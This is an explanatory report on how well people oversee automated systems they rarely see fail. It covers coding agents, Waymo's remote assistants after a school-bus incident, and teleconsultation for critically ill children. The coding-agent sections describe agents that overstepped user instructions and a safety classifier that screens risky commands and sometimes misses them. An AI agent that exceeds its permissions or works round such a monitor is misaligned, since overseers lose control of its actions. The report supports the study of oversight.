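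Some of an agent's errors are found only when somebody examines the finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete two rounds of three short Python tasks with a coding agent. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. Its code for another failed the automatic tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. Its code for the remaining task had a silent defect, which passed the tests but broke a written requirement. In a billing task, for instance, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

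Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that their solution was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond running the required tests, but in 23 cases this was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of these they did not recognise what it meant.

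AI errors were not rare in this experiment. The agent's code was wrong in four tasks out of six, and programmers still missed most of the silent defects, so frequent errors are not enough to make people good at finding them. Knowledge of programming seems to have mattered more:

| Self-rated Python skill | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 17% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39% |
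| Advanced | 7 | 57% |

The beginner and advanced groups are very small, so the exact percentages mean little. But experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that practice at using an AI does not replace knowledge of the work. If the same is true in medicine, the rural generalist would learn more from reading scans with bleeds than from more time with the AI tool. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so an employer could not rely on them to ask for help.

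A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If a single success is enough to end this alertness, overseers of a reliable agent would be less alert nearly all the time.

The evidence for this is thin, as Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge. The 11 cases came from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, with success rates from 8% to 75% across tasks. The difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty. But when the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, participants fixed it 39% of the time. If the warning's effect had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. Chance or differences between the people probably explain part of the drop.

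Participants improved more clearly after the researchers showed them, at the end of the first round, the results for their first three solutions. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of them recognised the defect when they checked, though they did not check more often. Everyone saw the results, so some of this gain could have come from practice.

### Watching instead of approving

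Experienced users of a coding agent are more likely to let it run without approving its actions, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer.

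The data fit this interpretation, but they don't show that experienced users catch more dangerous commands. The most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance. A person can interrupt in time only if she is watching and the harm takes time to happen, and a command that deletes files may finish before she has read it.

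Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before releasing it. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people may keep approving each step for longer.

### Handing routine approval to a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review by a classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, while the classifier checks riskier actions such as shell commands and web requests. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to allow something harmful. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

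The case for this change is strong for routine commands. In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. These rates imply a d′ of about 3.6. If the testers in the August experiment refused safe commands as often as ordinary users refuse prompts (3%), their d′ was about 0.8. The gap is very large, though the comparison is rough because the rates come from different people and different commands.

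Outside tests that Anthropic commissioned also found the classifier effective, though not perfect. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that automated review is better than constant requests for approval. He also points out that the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands, and would like more independent confirmation.

The evidence from real sessions is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had already flagged, and found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. These shares could differ even if both methods were equally safe, because they depend on how many harmless sessions the system flags. For example, if ten of every 10,000 sessions of each kind involved serious harm, and the system caught all ten but flagged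 159 manual sessions and 417 automated ones in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Users may also have chosen different methods for different kinds of work.

Automated review still leaves people with difficult decisions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission, so users still have to be clear about what the agent may do. Blocking dangerous commands also does not catch errors such as a billing program that ignores refunds. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

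People who review only those changes will have more time for each decision but will see fewer commands and may get worse at reading them, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues would prefer to improve human review, with deliberate pauses at important points, rotation of overseers, and training to recognise fatigue. The August experiment compared the classifier with people answering ordinary permission prompts, which is probably one of the weakest forms of human oversight, and did not test any such improvements.

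In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code. But developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without a close look more often than other developers did.

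## Driverless cars: a remote assistant and a stopped school bus

Unlike a coding agent, which may ask its user to approve hundreds of commands, a driverless taxi asks a person for help only when its software meets an ambiguous situation. On 12 January 2026, one such request went wrong in Austin, Texas, involving a car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the events in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

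At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. The empty Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by, this time on the Waymo's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and there was no crash.

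In most of the experiments on medical images and code, people failed to catch a machine's error. Here the software had stopped the car correctly, but a remote assistant's wrong answer led it to start moving again. The software could have rejected that answer but did not.

### Violations before and after a recall

Waymo had recalled the software in 3,067 cars a month earlier because of a different fault. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars had stopped or slowed for a school bus and then set off again too early. The software is designed to avoid obstructing buses, and after an update in August 2025 it sometimes classified the car as being in the bus's way. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault.

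The Austin school district reported five more violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 since the start of the school year, as School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused, according to Shepardson's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

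In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the software fix had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA has not published the total, and the number of later incidents that involved a remote assistant is not public. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

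The count also depends on how incidents are detected. Phil Koopman, an engineer who works on driverless car safety, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, somebody has to see the car and report it. Koopman expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so the cause of the January event may not be settled until 2027 or later.

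### How remote assistance works

Waymo's remote assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, explained that the software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could proceed confidently by itself. The system passes the request to an available assistant certified for that kind of question. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a car is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.

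The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras. On average, the car receives an answer within "a matter of seconds", including the time the assistant takes to look and respond. Meanwhile, the software keeps driving and working on the problem, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. It may use or reject any answer that arrives. The assistant then returns to a general pool to wait for another car's request.

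Other companies have similar systems, with some differences. Zoox's assistants can see the car's planned next move. Aurora's driverless lorries are supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway, if they get no response.

About 70 Waymo assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drives more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half work in the United States, in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. Assistants' training includes simulations based on recordings of real events, and they must requalify every six months. Waymo scores them on how correctly and quickly they handle requests, and suspends an assistant's certificate immediately after a mistake.

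Waymo calls all this advice, since the software makes the final decision. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the assistants are drivers "in a very real sense". Which description is right probably depends on what the assistant is asked. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car's sensors can show that the path is unsafe. But when an assistant is asked whether a bus has its signals on, the software could not determine that itself, and it has much less to check the answer against. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Markey's office, says the Austin event casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

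### How many school buses an assistant sees

Nothing in the public record shows that the assistant in Michigan rarely dealt with school buses. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If Waymo followed its own rules, the assistant was also certified to answer this kind of question. Nobody outside the company knows how many encounters lead to a question or how many assistants share the questions. Waymo treats the frequency of requests as a trade secret, and all seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to disclose theirs.

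A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing figures. Suppose Waymo's cars meet 5,000 school buses a week for 36 school weeks, or 180,000 a year. Filling one seat day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so 70 seats need about 294 people. The table assumes the assistants share the questions equally.

| Encounters in which an assistant answers a question | Questions per assistant per year, shared by all 294 | Questions per assistant per year, shared by 30 |
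|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 600 |
| 1% | 6 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 6 |

The assistant could have answered fewer than one such question a year, or about 17 every school week. School buses also run at fixed times, so people on some shifts would see far more of them than people on others.

The prevalence of active signals among the cases assistants see is equally uncertain. Buses with active signals are a small part of traffic, but assistants see only the cases that the software sends them. If it mainly sends cases where it has already detected flashing lights, the signals could be active nine times in ten, and the low-prevalence effect would not make an assistant miss them. If it sends a case for every parked yellow bus, active signals could be rare.

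One wrong answer also doesn't tell us much about how much practice the assistants had. Suppose they answer 50 questions about school buses a week, as in the middle row of the table, and are right 99% of the time. They would still make a mistake about every two weeks, so the wrong answer may have come from an experienced assistant.

### Reasons for a wrong "No"

One possible explanation is that the remote assistant had a poor view of the bus. It was daylight and the weather was clear, but at least one lane and a turning lane separated the Waymo from the bus. Three cars drove through the gap and could have briefly hidden the stop arms. Flashing lights can also look dark to someone who glances at them between flashes. The NTSB worked from video evidence, and the bus had several outside cameras, but clear footage from the bus would not show what the assistant could see.

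Lighting may be a more general difficulty. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with the school district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that its engineers thought the appearance of the lights mattered, at least to the software.

The other traffic may have misled the assistant. Four cars had passed the bus before the assistant answered, and a person might reasonably take that as a sign that those drivers could see no signals. That sign is unreliable, because American drivers pass school buses illegally about 39.3 million times a year, according to a survey cited in School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Shepardson reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send its question. The NTSB says only that the car sent it after stopping, so it is unclear whether the traffic also influenced the software.

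The question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" is also awkwardly worded. It combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. Someone in a hurry might think "signals" means turn signals. The wording also doesn't make clear that the car may drive on if the answer is no. Asking "Is it safe and legal to pass this bus?" would make that clear, but the assistant would also need to know Texas law. The NTSB does not say whether the assistant could answer "I can't tell".

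Pressure to answer quickly may have contributed, since Waymo measures how long assistants take. A fast answer is worth little here, because passengers lose only a few seconds if the car waits needlessly for a bus, while a wrong "No" can put a child in front of a moving car. Suppose that only 1% of the buses an assistant sees have active signals, that her d′ is 3, and that a wrong "No" is 1,000 times as bad as a needless wait. By the formula for the best criterion, β is then 99 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.1, and the best c is about −0.8. She would miss about 1% of active signals and hold up the car at 23% of the other buses. So even if active signals were rare among the questions, their rarity would not justify a strict criterion.

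Two other explanations raised in Markey's report look unlikely. One is that the assistant had no American driving licence, but Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its staff in the Philippines, and this assistant was in Michigan. The other is that the assistant saw outdated pictures because of a slow connection. The median delay from Waymo's American centres is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms stayed out from before the question until after the answer, so only a much longer delay than usual could have hidden them.

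Waymo should be able to settle much of this because it logs every interaction. It could check how many school bus questions this assistant had answered in the past year, how many of those buses had active signals, and how long this answer took. It already trains people on recordings, so it could also show the same video to other certified assistants. If most of them said "No", the view or the wording would be the more likely cause. If the mistakes came mainly from people who had seen few school buses, exposure would matter. Waymo could test the view and the wording separately by removing the passing cars from some copies of the video and rewording the question in others.

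### Rare hazards in dashboard videos

Laboratory work shows that people miss rare road hazards. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed volunteers third-of-a-second dashboard-camera clips and asked whether each contained a hazard. Hazards included pedestrians, animals and cars braking suddenly. Each volunteer did one session with common hazards and another with rare ones. All the volunteers had driving licences. Each experiment had 16 volunteers, except the last, which had 32.

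| Feedback | Missed when hazards were commoner | Missed when hazards were rarer |
|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 18.2% (at 50% prevalence) | 39.7% (at 4%) |
| After every clip, with a chance to correct answers | 18.0% (at 50%) | 34.1% (at 4%) |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% (at 50%) | 25.6% (at 4%) |
| None after individual clips | 23.6% (at 50%) | 26.6% (at 4%) |
| After every clip | 36.6% (at 10%) | 56.9% (at 1%) |

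In the first experiment, c rose from 0.24 to 0.99 when hazards became rare, while d′ did not change significantly. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the best c at 4% prevalence would have been about 1.26, so the volunteers were not unreasonably strict by that standard. On a real road, however, failing to brake is usually much worse than braking unnecessarily.

Half of the volunteers in the last experiment read a warning to look out for rare events because people often miss them. The warning made no significant difference. With only five hazards per person at 1% prevalence, a modest benefit could have gone undetected, but a company should not count on a reminder to solve the problem.

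Without feedback after individual clips, the effect of prevalence almost disappeared. Telling the volunteers that hazards would be rare therefore did not, on its own, make them much stricter. This weakens the suggestion from the blood-cell research that mammographers miss cancers because they already know that cancers are rare. Remote assistants discuss a sample of their cases with a team leader each month, but they may rarely learn whether an ordinary answer was right. If so, the effect could be weak among them even if active signals are rare.

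The task differs from remote assistance in other ways. The volunteers had a third of a second to spot a sudden danger of any kind, and their only training was 40 practice clips. The assistant had seconds to answer a specific question about a stationary bus. Kosovicheva and colleagues cite a driving-simulator experiment that is closer in subject, in which people had to report every bus and motorcycle they saw. They were slower to notice whichever was rare on their route. But they had to search the traffic for buses, whereas the assistant was asked about a bus the Waymo had already detected.

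### One pool for several cities

Pooling overseers across cities can give each person more practice with unusual cases. Suppose one kind of road closure confuses the cars ten times a year in each of six cities. If each city has its own desk with one seat filled day and night, each desk needs 4.2 people, and each person sees about 2.4 of these closures a year. If two seats are enough for all six cities, the pool needs 8.4 people, and each sees about 7.1. But only about 1.2 of those come from any one city, half as many as a local assistant would see there.

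Pooling shows each assistant more closures only because fewer people are on duty. If the cars' other requests still kept six seats busy, a pooled assistant would see the same 2.4 closures a year, though from more places. A company can avoid this by sending all the closures to a few specialists. One specialist seat would take 4.2 people to staff, and each would see about 14 closures a year. Waymo's certificates for each type of request would make this routing possible, though McNamara does not say how many people hold each one. Hospitals make a similar choice when they let a distant specialist advise local doctors.

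Requests also become rarer as the software improves. McNamara says that requests per mile have fallen and that staffing will adjust. If Waymo cut its staff more slowly than requests fell, each assistant would get less practice, and the remaining requests would probably be harder, much as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

Local knowledge is harder to pool. A resident of Austin might know where the school buses stop on East Oltorf Street at eight in the morning, and would have been less likely to need the lights to understand what was happening. Training can replace some of this knowledge. Waymo teaches its staff in the Philippines local road rules, and Zoox gives its assistants extra training when it expands its service area. Neither company has published evidence of how well this training works.

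A remote assistant cannot get into a car and move it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that after a mass shooting in Austin, a Waymo blocked an ambulance, and a local police officer had to get into the car and drive it away. Many cars may also need help at the same time. School Bus Fleet describes a blackout in San Francisco when hundreds of Waymos stalled in intersections. If hundreds of cars sent requests at once to a pool of 70 assistants, most would have to wait, however experienced the assistants were.

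## Children in rural emergency departments: advice from a distant specialist

A rural doctor who seldom treats critically ill children can consult a distant specialist who treats them every day, by telephone or video. This is called teleconsultation. It is an obvious remedy for low exposure because the local doctor can draw on the specialist's experience without first acquiring their own. The research on teleconsultation does not involve AI, so it helps isolate how well relying on another person's experience works.

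### Few cases, and doses that depend on weight

About 85% of American children who need emergency care go to general departments, according to an estimate cited in *Medical practitioners' confidence in performing paediatric critical procedures in the emergency department*. Few of these children are critically ill. *Telemedicine Consultations and Medication Errors in Rural Emergency Departments* (Dharmar, Kuppermann and colleagues, 2013) covers eight Californian departments. Each treated between 4,000 and 10,000 patients a year, of whom only 10 to 30 were seriously ill or injured children. If six doctors shared the shifts equally, each would see about two to five such children a year.

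Ambulance crews have the same problem. *Pediatric pre-hospital emergencies in a rural region in northern Germany* (Dombrowski, Stentzel and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.7% of missions in one district involved patients under 18, and that about a tenth of these patients were critically ill or injured. That is roughly seven such patients a year for each of the district's 29 ambulances, and several crews share each ambulance.

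Prescribing for children is also harder than for adults, because many doses depend on the child's weight. Suppose a drug's dose is 10 mg per kilogram. A toddler who weighs 10 kg needs 100 mg, but a doctor who enters the weight in pounds by mistake will order 220 mg. A paediatrician would probably notice that 220 mg is a lot for a toddler, but a doctor who last gave the drug to a child two years ago may not know what dose is normal.

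California Healthline's *Patient Safety* describes an early study of four rural Californian emergency departments, in which 39% of the critically ill or injured children had at least one medication error. Among the children who were prescribed or given a drug, the share was 51%. The 39% is a share of children, although later papers sometimes cite it as a share of medication orders. It covers every kind of medication error, including errors in giving and recording drugs. Errors by the doctor affected about 12% of the children, and none of the errors caused harm.

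### Video against telephone

Critical care specialists at the University of California Davis Children's Hospital advise smaller hospitals day and night. *Telemedicine vs Telephone Consultations and Medication Prescribing Errors Among Referring Physicians* (Marcin, Lieng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether local doctors made fewer prescribing errors when the specialists advised them by video instead of by telephone. The trial included 696 acutely ill children under 15. They were treated at community and rural emergency departments, 15 in total, none of which had its own specialist in paediatric emergency or critical care medicine.

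This was a cluster-randomized trial, meaning that the researchers randomized whole departments rather than individual children. It was also a crossover trial, so every department used both video and the telephone at different times. Each department took part for two years, divided into six-month blocks. It used the telephone in one block, chosen at random, and video in the other three.

This design let the researchers compare each department with itself, so differences between a well-staffed hospital and a struggling one would not distort the result. The telephone block also came at different times in different departments, which helped them separate the effect of video from changes over time. Those changes were large, with the odds of an error 62% lower in a department's last six months than in its first six, after adjustment for the method of consultation.

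Three paediatric pharmacists then looked for prescribing errors in the medical records, without knowing which method the doctors had used.

| | Assigned to video | Assigned to telephone |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 537 | 159 |
| Children whose doctor got advice by video | 228 (42%) | 23 (14%) |
| Children whose doctor got advice by telephone | 309 (58%) | 136 (86%) |
| Drug orders | 1,901 | 513 |
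| Orders with a prescribing error | 98 (5.2%) | 26 (5.1%) |

The error rates were almost identical. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and time period, the odds of an error were 14% lower with video (odds ratio 0.86). But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.49 to 1.52, so the data are compatible with video halving the odds or raising them by half.

More than half of the children assigned to video got a telephone consultation instead. The researchers had expected this, so they gave video three blocks out of four. They sent the specialists reminders but left the final choice to the doctors. Video takes longer, and the specialists may not always have expected seeing the child to help.

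The main analysis nevertheless compared children by the method assigned to them, because doctors might choose the telephone for a particular kind of patient. This keeps the comparison fair but makes any effect of video look smaller. Because 42% of one group and 14% of the other got video, the first group's error rate would be only about 15% lower even if a video call halved the error rate. That is very close to the adjusted estimate, so the result is consistent with a real benefit. However, the children whose doctors actually used video had slightly more errors than the others (5.4% of orders against 4.9%), which does not suggest a benefit.

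The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Marcin and colleagues had planned for an error rate of about 10% and a 70% reduction in the odds of an error. The actual rate was half what they expected, and the pharmacists agreed only moderately about what counted as an error.

### Advice after the prescription

The consultation typically took place about two and a half hours after the child arrived. By then the local doctor had already ordered most of the drugs, so even a perfect adviser couldn't have prevented errors in those orders.

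Suppose doctors had written 80% of their orders before the call, and that advice by video prevented half of the errors in the remaining 20%. The overall error rate would fall by only a tenth, from 5.1% to 4.6%. The researchers did not record what the specialists recommended, so nobody knows how many conversations dealt with drugs.

Every child in the trial had a doctor who consulted a specialist, so the trial compared two ways of consulting and did not test whether consulting is better than not consulting. Its results therefore do not show that remote advice is useless.

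*Telemedicine Consultation in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Lietz, Goreis and colleagues, 2026) compared advice with no advice, though only in simulation. In Vienna, 93 medical students and doctors each led two resuscitations of a newborn manikin, one alone and one with a remote specialist. Participants scored 33.0 out of 42 alone and 38.4 with advice. An ordinary telephone worked as well as a video system or augmented-reality glasses. When working alone, the best-trained participants scored about four points more than the least trained, according to the fitted trend, but this difference largely disappeared with advice.

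These results fit the idea that advice can replace exposure, but everyone had advice in the same scenario, a placental abruption, and none in the other, a shoulder dystocia. The researchers considered the two equally complex. If the abruption was easier, that could explain part of the improvement. It could also explain part of the narrowing gap between trained and untrained people, since many would have scored close to full marks. The only adviser knew both scenarios in advance. Most participants were students, and older rural doctors with long experience of other patients might respond differently.

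### Fewer transfers between hospitals

Video did reduce transfers to the children's hospital. *Impact of Tele-Emergency Consultations on Pediatric Interfacility Transfers* (Marcin, Sauers-Ford and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on the same 696 children, reports that 84.0% of those assigned to video were transferred there, compared with 90.6% of those assigned to the telephone. The adjusted risk ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.99). On average, assigning 16.5 consultations to video avoided one transfer, although the interval for that number runs from 9 to 88.

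| Comparison | Transferred, video | Transferred, telephone | Adjusted risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By method assigned | 84.0% | 90.6% | 0.93 |
| By method actually used | 73.7% | 92.1% | 0.81 |
| Only children who got the assigned method | 73.7% | 93.4% | 0.79 |

The larger effects in the lower rows are less trustworthy because doctors partly chose who got video. Among children assigned to video, those who came by ambulance were more likely to get a telephone call instead (68% versus 54%). If a child obviously needed intensive care, the two doctors may have seen no point in setting up a camera.

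Marcin and colleagues did not assess whether the avoided transfers were safe. They know of no child who went home from a participating department and then came back or needed admission to the children's hospital, but they did not follow the children up systematically.

Timing probably explains why video affected transfers and not prescriptions. The specialist joined the conversation before anyone had decided whether to transfer the child, and she had a direct say in that decision because a transferred child would come to her hospital. Seeing a child breathe may also be more useful for judging whether the child can stay than for checking the local doctor's dose calculation.

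### An earlier study that favoured video

The trial's result on errors was a disappointment because Dharmar and colleagues had found a large difference ten years earlier. They compared 234 seriously ill or injured children treated between 2003 and 2009:

| Consultation | Children | Drugs given | Drugs with a prescribing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 73 | 146 | 5 (3.4%) |
| Telephone | 85 | 167 | 18 (10.8%) |
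| None | 76 | 128 | 16 (12.5%) |

After adjustment, the odds of an error with video consultations were about a fifth of those with telephone consultations and an eighth of those with no consultation. Telephone consultations were not clearly better than no consultation.

This study was not randomized. Local doctors decided whether and how to consult, and those who found time to set up a video call may have been more careful or had a calmer department that day. The researchers also could not tell whether the advice came before or after the errors. With only five errors in the video group, chance could have made the difference look larger than it was.

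The hospitals had also changed by the time of the trial. None of the eight earlier departments had computerized ordering, and no pharmacist checked the drugs before staff gave them. All the departments in the trial used computerized ordering, which may have prevented some of the errors that a specialist would once have caught. Dosing errors still accounted for 77% of the remaining errors.

The many switches from video to telephone in the trial are a less convincing explanation, because video still showed no advantage when the later researchers compared children by the consultation they actually received, as Dharmar and colleagues had done. The remaining explanations are better ordering systems, differences between the patients, and luck. I would give most weight to the randomized trial, but it can't rule out that video was useful in departments with no other safeguard.

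### Knowing when to ask

Another finding from the 2013 study is more relevant to the problem of low exposure. Of 505 children in the most urgent category, 336 (two-thirds) had no specialist consultation, even though telephone advice was available around the clock and the study's protocol recommended a video consultation for every child in that category.

Some of these children surely did not need a specialist. Children whose doctors did not consult one had a lower average risk score than those whose doctors phoned, so the doctors seem to have had some sense of which children were sickest. But doctors who can tell when a child is very ill may not be able to tell when they are about to make a mistake, and one in eight of the drugs given to the children without a consultation involved an error.

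Doctors are often poor judges of their own accuracy. *Bold and Wrong*, an article from the medical malpractice insurer CRICO, describes an experiment in which doctors diagnosed written cases. They were right in 55% of the easier cases and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. They generally did not ask for more tests or consultations in the harder cases. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, doctors' median confidence was 8 out of 10 whether or not they had solved the case.

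Asking for help can be treated as a task of detecting one's own errors. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, trainee doctors wanted to consult an extra resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right. If the first figure is the hit rate and the second the false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.24, and the difference could have been due to chance. The trainees were quite willing to ask for help but could not tell when they needed it, so encouraging them to ask more often would mostly have produced more requests, with little improvement in how well they chose which cases to ask about.

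A rule can remove the need for this judgement. Boyle, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and acceptability of pediatric expert teleconsultation during critical ambulance transports*, ran 72 simulated emergencies in parked ambulances near Boston. Pairs of paramedics treated an infant manikin with a cardiac arrest, respiratory failure or a prolonged seizure, and each pair could call a paediatric emergency physician. Half of the pairs followed their usual practice of phoning when they needed further orders. The researchers told the other half to call by video as soon as they had first assessed the patient.

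| | Usual practice | Told to call after first assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in which the crew tried to call | 17 of 36 (47%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Average time of first attempt | 8.6 minutes | 2.6 minutes |

All the cases were life-threatening, and the researchers had designed them to prompt a call. More than half of the emergencies in which nobody called were cardiac arrests, perhaps because the paramedics were too busy to call. The instruction came together with the video equipment, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but a camera alone seems unlikely to have doubled the number of calls. Whether the early calls led to better treatment is a question for a later paper.

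A rule that requires departments to call takes up specialists' time. Specialists advising by video rated their workload at 74 out of 100, compared with 39 for those on audio. The number of calls from rural emergency departments would be manageable. If all eight departments in the 2013 study had called about every seriously ill or injured child, the children's hospital would have received at most about five calls a week.

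### Four conditions for useful advice

These studies suggest that a consultation must meet four conditions to prevent an error caused by a local clinician's lack of practice.

1. The local clinician recognises the need to call, or a rule makes her call.
2. The call comes before the decision.
3. The specialist learns enough about the patient to give the right advice.
4. The local team carries out the advice.

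Video mainly helps by showing the specialist what the local doctor would otherwise have to describe. Armfield, Coulthard and colleagues (2014), in *The effectiveness of telemedicine for paediatric retrieval consultations*, say this includes the child, the monitor, the ventilator settings and medical images. In a survey they cite, 90.5% of the specialists but only 55% of the local clinicians disagreed that a telephone call would have done as well. Even with video, some specialists in California could not open the local hospital's records and had to ask for test results.

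The fourth condition can fail when nobody is sure who is in charge. In interviews after the Boston simulations, one physician reported feeling more like the leader of the resuscitation than an adviser, and not knowing how far to go. An adviser also wastes the crew's time by recommending something they can't do, and paramedics complained that physicians did not know the crew's protocols or what paramedics were allowed to do.

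If each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met, the chance that a consultation prevents the error is their product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Suppose a clinician recognises the need to call a specialist half the time, and 30% of those calls come before the decision. If the specialist learns enough in 90% of those early calls, and the team then follows the advice 90% of the time, timely and informed advice is followed in 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 12%, of the cases that needed a call. These numbers are invented, although the first is close to what the Boston crews did under usual practice.

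| | Calls | In time | Learns enough | Carried out | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 30% | 90% | 90% | 12% |
| Perfect view of the patient | 50% | 30% | 100% | 90% | 14% |
| Earlier calls | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 36% |
| Early calls required by a rule | 95% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 69% |

The share of errors prevented can never exceed the smallest factor in the product. If 30% of calls come in time, even a specialist who sees everything, makes no mistakes and has every recommendation followed would prevent at most 30% of the errors. A hospital that bought better cameras would gain almost nothing until its doctors called earlier.

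The calculation leaves out that a late call can still correct the next dose, that a specialist can give bad advice, and that the four probabilities may affect one another. For example, a rule that produced far more calls than the specialists could handle would leave them less time to learn about each patient, which would lower the third probability.

### Advice for people who check AI

None of these studies involved AI, so applying the four conditions to AI oversight is an inference. The need for timely advice probably carries over most directly, since advice about a coding agent's command is useless once the command has deleted the database. This condition may be easier to meet with software than with a child having a seizure, because software can hold a command until a second person has answered.

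Doctors are likely to find it harder to recognise when to ask for help with AI. A very sick child gives a doctor visible reasons to worry. But if an AI tool misses a bleed on a head scan and the scan also looks normal to the rural generalist, she has no reason to phone a specialist, however good the specialist's advice would be.

She could follow a rule for when to call the specialist, but the rule would have to depend on something other than the tool's findings. Calling about every bleed the tool reported would leave out the bleeds it missed, which is also the drawback of having senior staff check only the mammograms that an AI flags. A rule based on the patient, such as calling about everyone with a sudden, severe headache, would include some of the missed bleeds.

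A limited view should be less of a problem for a specialist reading a scan than for one watching a child through an emergency department camera, because the hospital can send her the complete scan. She would need the scan itself rather than the tool's summary, which would repeat the tool's mistake. The generalist would also need clear authority to follow the specialist's advice over the tool's result. Without it, the generalist might hesitate, like the radiologists in Munich who felt legally bound to follow up findings they did not believe.

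## Pilots, mammogram readers and endoscopists: minimum practice

An organisation can require its own staff to stay in practice instead of relying on a distant specialist. Aviation and breast screening both require people who have not done enough of the work recently to stop doing it alone until they have caught up.

### Separate counts for separate skills

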